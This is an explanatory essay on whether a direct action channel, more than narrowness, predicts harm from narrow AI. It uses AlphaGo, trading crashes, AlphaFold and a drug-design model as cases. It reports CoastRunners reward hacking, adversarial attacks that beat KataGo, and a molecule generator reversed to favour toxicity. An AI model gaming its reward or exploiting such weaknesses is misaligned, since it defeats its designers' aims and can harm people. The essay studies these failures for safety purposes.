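# Narrow AI systems that act in the world, compared with game-playing AI

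## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Narrow AI is software that does one kind of job, such as choosing moves in the board game Go, ranking posts in a social feed or placing orders on a stock exchange. General AI, by contrast, means a system that could do most of the mental work people do. The word "narrow" often sounds somewhat reassuring, since a program that can only play Go seems unable to do much damage.

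The reassurance has held for games. When Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the worst consequence was a lost match. But trading programs much simpler than AlphaGo helped cause the flash crash of May 6, 2010. US share indices, already down more than 4 percent that day, fell another 5 to 6 percent in minutes and recovered almost as fast, according to the regulators' summary reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The fall briefly erased about $1 trillion of market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

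After AlphaGo's win, Jonathan Tapson, a professor quoted by Western Sydney University, asked what would happen if an AI brought equally unforeseen methods to the stock market. He was worried about superhuman skill, but the 2010 stock market crash happened without it. Another explanation is that the danger depends on where a system's outputs go. AlphaGo's moves change a board, whereas an exchange fills a trading program's orders with somebody's money. If this explanation is right, the narrowness of a system's task is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. Nine sets of cases, from protein prediction to driverless cars, can test this explanation once the terms are defined.

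### Tasks, objectives and extremes

A *narrow task* is one kind of job with a fixed type of input and output. For example, a spam filter takes in a message and outputs a label. A *closed game* is a task whose states, moves and score all follow from fixed rules, inside a computer or on a board. Noughts and crosses is a closed game, and so is Go.

An *optimizer* is a program that searches for, or learns to find, outputs that score high on a stated measure, called its *objective*. A satnav comparing routes is an optimizer, and its objective might be the shortest journey time. A program that follows one fixed rule, such as selling a set number of shares every minute, barely counts as an optimizer, though its effects can still be large. Some optimizers get their skill from *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error in which choices that earn a higher numerical reward become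 more likely.

Often nobody can measure what people want, so builders choose a *proxy*, an objective that stands in for the real aim but may not always match it. Exam marks are a proxy for learning, but a school can raise them by drilling pupils on old papers. On social media the usual proxy is *engagement*, which is users' recorded activity, such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. Watching a video to the end counts as engagement whether the viewer loved it or was appalled.

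*Harmful extremity* means an outcome that is far outside what the people affected would have accepted and does them real harm. A heating controller produces one if it heats a flat to 45 degrees overnight and kills the pets, but not if it leaves the flat a degree too warm. The definition includes harm because extreme outcomes are common and often harmless, as when a program plays a bizarre move in Go.

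In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the standard account of why optimizers go to extremes. He wrote that when a system optimizes an objective that depends on only *k* of *n* variables, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and that the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of them. For example, suppose a program chooses a delivery van's speed *v* over a 60-kilometre route, and its objective is to minimize the journey time, 60/*v* hours. Fuel use and danger to pedestrians rise with *v*, but neither is part of the objective. The program therefore picks the van's top speed, which also maximizes fuel use and danger.

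Russell wrote "often", and two replies address how often. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts the claim when maximizing pushes the measured variables to unusual values, but notes that it might not hold when they only need to reach plausible ones. For example, a van that only has to arrive by noon has no reason to race. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that extreme settings are likely only if the environment is perfectly known, which the real one never is. A program uncertain about its brakes would therefore leave a margin. This argument is reasonable for systems that estimate their own uncertainty and account for the consequences of being wrong. A fixed selling rule does neither, and can reach an extreme simply because it lacks information.

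A *safeguard* is a limit, check or stop outside the optimizer that bounds what its outputs can do. A household fuse, for example, cuts the current when it gets too high, whatever the toaster is doing, and a better toaster would still need one. For the van, the safeguard would be a governor on the engine.

### Three kinds of action channel

The *action channel* is the path by which a system's output changes the world. Some systems have none, such as a chess app playing against itself on a phone, which changes nothing outside the phone. Others act through people who decide what to do, as when someone reads a weather app's forecast and takes an umbrella. With a direct channel, the output takes effect without anyone approving it first, as when a thermostat switches on the boiler.

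Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, draw nearly the same distinction. They contrast an AI adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute transactions worth millions of dollars on its own. The task and even the model could be identical in both cases. They grade systems from 0 to 5 for "efficacy", which combines how much control a system has over its environment with how consequential that environment is, and they grade generality separately on the same range. AlphaGo gets 1 on each scale. ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot without tools, gets 3 for generality but only 2 for efficacy, because people have to act on what it writes. A Waymo driverless car gets 2 for generality and 4 for efficacy. These grades are judgments, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the efficacy scale a heuristic, but the grades show that a narrower system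 can have greater efficacy than a more general one.

Their three types of environment are simulated, human-mediated, and physical (made up of tangible objects). A share order fits none of them well, because it moves money in a real market without human approval but touches nothing tangible. A feed ranking is also hard to classify, because it goes straight to the screen but affects opinions only through the people who read it. A clearer test is whether a person judges the output before it takes effect. By that test, both the order and the ranking have direct channels, since readers and traders react only after the output has taken effect.

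Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, use this test when they define "directness of impact" as the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human in the loop. They distinguish it from goal-directedness, long-term planning and the freedom to choose one's own method. A system's impact can be direct but very limited. They give the example of factory robots, many of which run for long periods with no human operator but stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making.

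A channel can also change after it is designed. Richard Ngo, a researcher who discussed these questions with Drexler, expects strong pressure to take people out of the loop for the sake of efficiency. Ngo (2019) argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that a chief executive who cannot improve on an AI's advice no longer has a reason to be there. Long before that point, a manager may approve every recommendation without reading it, which makes the channel direct in practice even though a person still formally approves each recommendation.

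### Drexler's argument for bounded optimization

Eric Drexler of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute makes the most developed case for the safety of narrow systems. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future in which many task-focused services, some far better than any human, do the work that others expect from a single general agent. The blogger Scott Alexander applied the idea to Google Translate in *Book Review* (2019), writing that a superintelligent version would still be a translation app, with no wish to take over the world or even to get better at translating.

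Drexler argues that optimizing a system for a bounded task removes abilities the task doesn't need, as long as the optimization accounts for the resources required to build and run them. An efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path, just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers. Drexler says the many writers who assume that stronger optimization means more danger have in mind open-ended objectives pursued with few limits on resources.

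If an AI system's objective is bounded in space, time and scope, effects outside those bounds add nothing to its score, so the system does not pursue them. If the objective also penalizes resource use and unintended effects that matter to people, stronger optimization will reduce those effects. A penalty on computing power also helps, because it discourages the elaborate planning that a perverse scheme would need. Drexler considers such bounds and penalties natural for AI services.

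With a penalty for danger, *cv*², the delivery van's program minimizes 60/*v* + *cv*². The best speed is then the cube root of 30/*c* (provided the van can go that fast) instead of the van's maximum, and it falls as *c* rises. A stronger optimizer finds that moderate speed more exactly, so for this van Drexler is right that more optimization means less danger.

But the result depends on the term *cv*². Without it, the program chooses top speed, even though the van's task is just as narrow and the route is still 60 kilometres long. Removing off-task abilities does not help either, because speed is the on-task ability. A race car that cannot carry passengers can still leave the track and hit the crowd. Drexler's conditions concern what the objective counts, while "narrow" describes the type of input and output, so a system can easily be narrow without meeting the conditions. For example, a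 trading program may have one type of output and a deadline of one afternoon, but no penalty in its objective for how its orders affect prices.

Drexler himself considers systems that learn human-like skills by engaging with the world more problematic than systems whose expertise is confined to theorem proving or engineering design. Systems that act flexibly in the physical world can disrupt industry or serve on battlefields, and those that act flexibly in the world of human information can support political manipulation or just absorb people's attention. His example is XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included forming supportive emotional relationships with users and keeping conversations going as long as possible, which it did very well. He writes that the special risks arise from such systems' "potential for direct engagement with the world".

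This comes close to the action-channel explanation but doesn't endorse it. XiaoIce has a direct channel to its users, but it also has broader abilities than a Go program and a doubtful proxy, since a longer conversation may or may not be good for a lonely person. Any of these three features could explain the risk.

### The trading objection

In an exchange on an online forum about AI risk, a startup founder argued that companies would let AI make recommendations but would not hand it important decisions, because executives answer for the losses. Another participant asked whether algorithmic trading already refuted this. Trading is a narrow domain, but firms trust programs there with enormous sums, and Knight Capital had lost $440 million in under an hour because of a software fault.

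The answers were good. Traders watch their systems closely and put separate risk controls around them. The Knight loss had nothing to do with intelligence, and a human who types a few extra zeros can lose as much. In most trading systems, the sophisticated part only predicts prices. It has no representation of trades, dollars or position limits, and a simple layer of code turns its predictions into orders. The critic pointed out that if the risk controls are software too, they do not change the situation much. A more capable program might respond to an order-size limit by splitting one forbidden order into two permitted ones.

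The remark about prediction supports the critic more than its author intended. If the intelligent component is harmless by itself and simple code connects it to the exchange, its forecasts cause losses through that connection. Most of the danger can therefore lie outside the intelligent component.

The flash crash also came up in a separate discussion of the risks from narrow AI with no goals of its own. The opening essay treated the failure of a centralized service, such as an AI-run power grid, as a predictable problem that normal mechanisms would handle. A reader doubted that this applied to markets, citing the 2010 crash as evidence of their fragility, and said the rules introduced afterwards had failed to protect investors in another crash in August 2015. Neither discussion settled much. The two trading failures show that a narrow system that is not at all clever can cause very large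 losses, but they don't show that a strong optimizer is dangerous.

A reader of Alexander's review singled out trading for a different reason. Financial firms already used programs that keep learning while in use, and the reader expected these to be the first tools to turn into agents. David Krueger, then a doctoral student working on the question, replied in the same thread that builders have a good deal of control over this, because they can make a system myopic, meaning that it has no incentive to influence the world for the sake of later feedback. Chan and colleagues, including Krueger, later warned that even a simple predictor may score better by shifting users' interests than by predicting them well, depending on how it is trained.

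### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that a direct action channel, rather than narrowness, predicts harmful extremity. Five other explanations could also account for the contrast between Go and the stock market.

Russell's account leads to a rival explanation, that the harm comes from a bad proxy. Winning is the whole aim in Go, so the objective leaves nothing out, whereas clicks and trading volume leave out a great deal. If this explanation is right, a system with a direct channel and a well-chosen objective should do little harm, and a system with a bad objective should do harm even when people stand between it and the world.

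Other parties may also react, and unlike a Go opponent, they aren't limited to legal moves in a game. When a trading program sells, traders can stop buying and other programs can start selling too. With recommendation engines, people's reactions also corrupt the data. Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, argued that a recommendation engine learns from people who have already responded to its earlier suggestions, so nobody can tell how far it measures their tastes and how far it manipulates them. Separating the two would require observations that the engine's suggestions had not influenced.

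A third rival explanation is speed and scale. A clerk who misprices one item does little harm, but a program can repeat the same error thousands of times in a single morning. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave both factors out of their grades and say that adding them could improve the grading. The forum defence of trading firms suggests a fourth explanation, missing safeguards. On that view, a direct channel is tolerable as long as something outside the program can close it in time.

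The last rival explanation is general capability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect highly specialized agents to cause trouble within their own domain but not systemic effects across several sectors, which they associate with general-purpose systems. The flash crash partly fits this view. It spread from a futures contract to individual shares, but both belong to finance.

These explanations are compatible. A channel might make harm possible, while the proxy and the safeguards determine how much occurs. A more serious difficulty is that the hypothesis is partly true by definition. A system with no channel cannot harm anyone directly, so comparing AlphaGo with a trading program could not refute the hypothesis, and more examples of harmless board-game programs would not add evidence for it.

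The hypothesis is best tested on systems that have a channel. If it holds, direct systems should produce harmful extremity more often than systems that work through people when their tasks and objectives are as similar as possible. The best evidence would come from one model that first gave advice and later acted on it directly. A direct system that acts all day among strangers and seldom hurts them would count against any strong version of the hypothesis. Counting disasters is not enough, because the systems that went wrong get the most attention.

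Six questions, put to every case, make the comparison possible.

1. How narrow is the task? The answer depends on the types of input and output, however impressive the performance.
2. What does the system optimize, and how hard? A fixed selling rule sits at one end of this range, and a program that has played millions of games against itself at the other.
3. What do the outputs touch? This covers the kind of channel and also where it leads, since a robot arm in a cage and a car on a public road both act directly.
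4. How good is the proxy? The thing to look for is a cost to people that the objective leaves out.
5. Who or what reacts? Customers, rival programs and the system's own future training data can all respond to an output.
6. What can stop it, and how fast? A supervisor who needs an hour to notice a fault is little protection against a program that can lose the money in ten minutes.

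## AlphaGo and AlphaZero: extreme play that stays on the board

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, so no program can check them all.

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, started from the rules alone, played better and had a simpler design. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied one algorithm to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that a single design could handle all three. The training method is fairly general, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, so each program has a very narrow task,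 and the chess copy cannot play Go.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero uses a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. The network takes in a board position and outputs a list of probabilities, *p*, and a number, *v*. The list has one entry for each move and serves as a first guess at which moves are worth considering. The number estimates how the game will end, on a scale where a loss is −1, a draw is 0 and a win is +1. For example, a *v* of 0.4 could mean a 70 percent chance of winning and a 30 percent chance of losing.

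In chess, AlphaZero's list of move probabilities has 4,672 entries, enough to cover every way a piece could move from every square. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. In Go, the list has 362 entries, one for each point on the board and one for passing.

The first guess is often wrong, so AlphaZero checks it by looking ahead with Monte Carlo tree search. The current position is the root of the tree, and each move leads to a new position. Before every move during training, the program ran 800 simulations, each a single trip down the tree. *AlphaViT* (2024) divides the procedure into four steps: select, expand and evaluate, backup, and play.

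In the select step, the program walks down from the root and at each position takes the move with the highest score:

score = *Q* + *C* × *p* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average value that earlier simulations found after making this move. *n* is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and *N* is the number that have passed through the position. *C* sets how much the program explores. The second term is therefore a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. As *n* grows the bonus shrinks, and the move keeps attracting simulations only if its results are good. (In AlphaZero *C* also rises with the number of visits, but very slowly. With the settings in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020), 800 simulations add only about 0.04 to it.)

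Suppose a chess position has three legal moves, *C* is 1, and 16 simulations have passed through the position, so that √*N* is 4.

| Move | *p* | *n* | *Q* | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 0.6 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 4 / 12 = 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Bishop | 0.3 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.3 × 4 / 5 = 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Pawn | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.1 × 4 / 2 = 0.20 | 0.00 |

The network initially rated the knight move higher, but the bishop move has done better in the simulations, so the next simulation plays the bishop move. It continues down the tree until it reaches a position that no simulation has visited. The program then adds this position to the tree and runs the network on it, which is the expand and evaluate step.

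Suppose the network's estimate there is −0.9, which means an almost certain loss for the player choosing the move. In the backup step, the program adds this value to the record of every move on the path. The bishop's four earlier visits had a total value of 1.2, so the new total is 0.3 over five visits, and *Q* drops to 0.06. The bishop's score is now about 0.27 and the knight's is about 0.31, so the next simulation follows the knight. If the estimate had been +0.8 instead, the bishop's *Q* would have risen to 0.40 and the next simulation would have followed the bishop again.

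When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits, so a move cannot be chosen because of one lucky result. Silver and colleagues also argue that averaging over many positions lets the network's errors cancel out. Older chess programs assume the best reply at every level, which tends to carry the largest error up to the root.

### Self-play and the reward

AlphaZero's network starts with random parameters and learns from games in which the program plays both sides. At the end of each game, the rules give the result *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1. The program then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity for the positions in the game:

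(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term measures how badly the network predicted the result. If the network estimated 0.4 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities, **p**, match the shares of visits that the search gave to each move, **π**. The last term keeps the network's parameters, *θ*, from growing too large. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so copying the search improves the network, and the improved network makes the next search better.

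Only the game's result earns a reward. Capturing a queen helps only if it leads to a win, and a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

AlphaZero's training was optimization on a huge scale. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialized chips to generate the training games, and the chess version played 44 million games in nine hours. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

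AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match with one minute per move, the fully trained program won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It beat the shogi champion Elmo by 90 games to 8 with 2 draws, and beat a version of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's previous Go program, by 60 games to 40. In chess, it examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

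### Lee Sedol and move 37

AlphaGo had already produced the best-known example of play that looked extreme to people. According to *AlphaGo*, Google DeepMind's history of the project, the program first studied thousands of expert games and then played against versions of itself. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016.

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move was so unconventional that professional commentators first took it for a mistake, as Demis Hassabis recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026). About a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Fan Hui explained on Google Arts & Culture that AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a player would choose the move.

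That number was an estimate of how often people would play the move, not of how good it was. With *p* at 0.0001, the bonus in the selection formula is tiny, but it grows while simulations try other moves, so the search can still reach the unlikely one. Once a simulation tries that move and finds a high value, *Q* leads later simulations to choose it again. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which helped him to his only win, was just as improbable by the same measure.

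Programs have since become much stronger. In July 2026 the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the Go program KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favor in each game, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). The handicap was worth roughly 18 points. Before the match Shin said that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, as International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reported. In chess, Stockfish 18 was already stronger than any human, even on old or cheap hardware. Stockfish 19 is up to 44 Elo rating points stronger, enough to score about 56 percent against Stockfish 18.

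### Two protections that come together in Go

The output of all this optimization is a legal move. The list of 362 Go moves has no entry for distracting the opponent or buying more computers, and more training doesn't add one. (A language-model agent that plays chess by typing commands into a computer has a much longer list.)

The short list of legal moves is only part of the protection. Go is safe because a move changes only the state of a game. If an engineer wired each point on the board to a valve in a chemical plant, AlphaGo would still output only legal moves, but some of them could kill people.

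Go programs influence people outside a match. Professionals study the programs' moves, and the commentator Park Jung-sang told The Korea Times that without ten years of training with AI, even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult for human players. This influence depends on what people decide to do with what they learn, and its main effect has been to improve how they play Go.

The objective in Go is also exact, because winning is the whole aim. Russell's warning about missing variables therefore hardly applies. AlphaZero's reward leaves out the margin of victory and the elegance of the play, and the program may well sacrifice both, but this harms nobody. The objective also meets Drexler's condition that it be bounded in space, time and scope, since the reward depends on a single game.

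Go always has both an exact objective and no outside channel, so we cannot tell from Go alone which of the two explains AlphaGo's good record. A game with a bad objective and no outside channel would be a useful comparison.

### CoastRunners: a bad proxy in a closed game

Most people would say that the aim of the boat-racing video game CoastRunners is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that OpenAI trained on the game by reinforcement learning, using the score as the reward. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well the program raced.

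The program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It did not need to finish the race to score 20 percent higher on average than human players.

Circling can be the best policy, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the full course takes 100 seconds and has 20 targets worth 10 points each, so a clean race earns 200 points. Circling a lagoon with three targets that reappear every 10 seconds earns 30 points a lap, or 300 points in the same time. A weak optimizer might never find the lagoon and would race more or less as intended, but a stronger one would find it and keep circling.

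Google DeepMind (2020) treats the targets in CoastRunners as a "shaping" reward, one given along the way to make a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward tracks a quantity that depends only on the current state, such as distance covered along the course. It adds points when that quantity rises and subtracts the same number when it falls by the same amount. If a boat gains 50 points by moving forward and loses 50 by returning to where it started, a full circle earns nothing. The CoastRunners targets gave points on every lap and subtracted none for going back.

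CoastRunners is a closed game, like Go, but its score was a poor proxy for what the researchers wanted. A closed game guarantees an exact score, but that score may not match what people want.

The behaviour was as extreme as Russell's account predicts. The objective left out finishing the race and avoiding collisions and fire, and the program sacrificed all three. On a real lake, the same behaviour would have burned boats and probably injured people. In the game it harmed nobody, and Clark and Amodei call it "harmless and amusing". A bad proxy can therefore produce extreme behaviour without causing harm.

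That result does not rule out the proxy explanation for systems that do have a channel. Clark and Amodei's suggested remedies all concern the objective: learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, and inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. If the same program steered a real boat, either a better objective or disconnecting the program from the rudder could prevent the collisions.

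### KataGo: superhuman play with a gross flaw

An exact objective does not guarantee that a program will pursue it well either. KataGo, the program that played Shin, learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat KataGo. Each attacking program could make only legal moves. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies.

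The first attack worked on KataGo with its search switched off, a setting in which KataGo still played about as well as a top-100 European player. The attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9 percent of games after using 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against KataGo with this rule.

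The researchers trained a new attacker against the protected version, and it found a different weakness. The attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often didn't fall until one move before it lost the ring.

This second attacker won 97.3 percent of games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware. Averaging over many positions reduces errors that differ from one position to the next, but it probably helps much less here because the network misjudges the ring in position after position.

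The attacking programs were so weak at Go that amateurs beat them easily. People could also use the ring attack. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert player, learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without computer help. The co-author also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, whereas Shin needed a two-stone head start to win by ordinary play.

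### How the defences fared

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. This stopped the original attacker, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47 percent of games against an updated network at 4,096 simulations per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board in patches.

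| Defence | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 network) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on more ring positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
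| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each win rate is for one particular attacker, so the rows are not an exact ranking of the defences. The defences did make attacks harder. For example, the new attacker that won 81 percent of games against a defended network at 512 simulations won only 4 percent at 4,096. But none of the three defences withstood every newly trained attacker, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring.

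Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a likely cause. Because the program and its opponent have the same strengths and blind spots, training gives it little incentive to explore positions that both misjudge. KataGo's volunteers switched their public training run to transformers in August 2026 because the new networks were stronger and more efficient, according to KataGo's training site. Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that this change alone will not remove the weakness.

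KataGo's failures also bear on the explanation that harm comes from other parties reacting. The attacker adapted to KataGo and exploited its weaknesses, as a rival trader might, and KataGo lost catastrophically, but no one outside the game lost anything. Wang and colleagues call failures in Go "entertaining" but warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars could have dire consequences. A Go loss costs money only when people stake money on the result, as the organizers of the 2026 match did when they promised Shin a bonus of 50 million won for each game he won.

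## AlphaFold and a drug-design model: outputs that people must act on

Like AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has a narrow task, but its outputs describe the real world. It predicts the shapes of proteins, the molecules that carry out many of the functions of living cells. Each prediction is a file of coordinates, which affects the world only when people act on it, perhaps by using it to decide which drug to test next.

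### How AlphaFold predicts a shape

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, but finding it in a laboratory takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that experimenters had worked out the shapes of about 100,000 proteins by 2021, out of billions with known amino acid sequences.

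AlphaFold takes in a protein's amino acid sequence and similar sequences from other organisms. *Starting at Go* explains that the similar sequences help because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, even if they are far apart on the chain. For example, if a bulky amino acid has replaced a small one at position 20 in several species, and a small one has replaced a bulky one at position 150 in the same species, those two positions probably touch.

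The first part of the network builds a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and repeatedly revises it so that all the entries could fit a single three-dimensional shape. For example, if amino acid A is 5 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) from B and B is 5 Å from C, then A cannot be 20 Å from C. The second part starts with every amino acid at the same point, then moves and turns each one into place. The network feeds the result back into itself several times to refine it.

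AlphaFold learned mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein shapes that laboratories have measured. During training, the program lines up the predicted and true shapes at each amino acid in turn and measures how far each atom is from its true position. The objective is to minimize these distances, with a cap on each one. If the cap were 10 Å, errors of 1, 2 and 40 Å would count as 1, 2 and 10, so one badly placed atom could not dominate the score. Jumper and colleagues then used a trained network to predict the shapes of about 350,000 more sequences, kept the most confident predictions, and trained a new network on both these and the measured shapes.

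AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how closely the distances between nearby atoms will match the real ones. When Jumper and colleagues averaged the scores over each of 10,795 protein chains, the relation was close to one-to-one:

measured accuracy = 0.997 × confidence − 1.17

A chain with a confidence of 90 therefore had an accuracy of about 89 on average. Individual chains varied around this line, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.76.

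### From a contest to a standard tool

In 2020 DeepMind entered the second version of AlphaFold in CASP14, a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet released. AlphaFold's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å), while the next best method's was 2.8 Å. Randolph recalls in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that John Moult, who co-founded the contest, said AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem. Moult adds that related problems remain, such as predicting how proteins switch between shapes.

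More than 3 million researchers had used AlphaFold's public database by November 2025 (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaFold*). By September 2026 the database held over 260 million predictions, including new ones for viruses that infect people (Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*). AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and potential drugs.

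Newer systems have since overtaken AlphaFold on some tasks. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, announced a system more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar cases in one benchmark. In May, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reported on ESMFold2, another protein-folding program, and the open atlas of proteins produced with it. DeepMind has broken up the AlphaFold team and moved many of its members to other projects, including some based on Gemini, its general-purpose model, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*.

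### What happens when a prediction is wrong

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions with shapes that laboratories had measured by X-ray crystallography.

| Confidence score | Median error | Positions off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

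The confidence score is a useful guide to where errors are likely, but some errors occur where it is high. In a protein of 300 amino acids that all score above 90, an average of about 30 would be more than 2 Å out of place. Errors were as common among the amino acids that biologists had singled out for discussion as among the rest. AlphaFold 2 also ignores other molecules attached to the protein, which can change its shape. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore recommend treating predictions as hypotheses and checking the details by experiment.

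If a biologist relies on a wrong prediction, the usual result is a failed experiment. The laboratory loses some money and perhaps several weeks, which is far from a severe harm. A drug based on the wrong protein shape would also have to pass laboratory tests and clinical trials before it could reach patients outside those trials.

Failures like this are routine in protein design, where a program proposes a new protein instead of predicting the shape of an existing one. In November 2026 a laboratory tested 322 small proteins based on designs by OpenAI's GPT-6.2, and only 35 attached to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). The laboratory could discard the other 287 without harm.

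Biologists who have AlphaFold still run experiments. Hassabis and colleagues cite an independent analysis suggesting that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40 percent more new experimental structures. Productive laboratories may have adopted it sooner, so AlphaFold may not have caused the whole increase.

People are only part of the reason for this record, because AlphaFold also has most of the other features that could explain it. Its objective rewards agreement with measured protein shapes, which is close to what biologists want. Proteins don't change shape in response to a prediction, whereas traders change their orders when prices fall. Users also have weeks to find a mistake. A system with a harmful objective, whose outputs people must also act on, is a better test of what people contribute.

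### A molecule generator with its objective reversed

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had built a program that proposes new molecules as possible medicines. Its objective rewarded predicted usefulness against a disease and penalized predicted toxicity. Before a Swiss arms-control conference in 2021, the organizers asked the company to discuss how people could misuse such software. The company's researchers reversed the toxicity part of the objective, so the program rewarded predicted toxicity. Fabio Urbina and three co-authors described the result in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2022.

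*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reports that the program produced about 40,000 molecules that scored above the researchers' threshold in under six hours. They included known chemical weapons and new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity. Nobody made any of them, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). The 40,000 are therefore predictions, and an unknown share may be wrong or impossible to make. But the known weapons on the list show that the program was finding real poisons.

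The delivery van from the first section shows how much reversing one term matters. The van's program minimized 60/*v* + *cv*², where *cv*² was the penalty for danger, and chose a moderate speed. If somebody changes the plus sign to a minus, both terms fall as the speed rises, so the program chooses top speed. The molecule generator had a penalty of the kind Drexler describes, but a penalty inside the objective does not protect against a person who can edit the objective.

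Changing the program's objective was enough to turn a search for medicines into a search for poisons. Its task was equally narrow before and after the change, and neither version could act on the world directly. As in CoastRunners, the objective led to extreme outputs that harmed no one, here because they remained a list on a computer.

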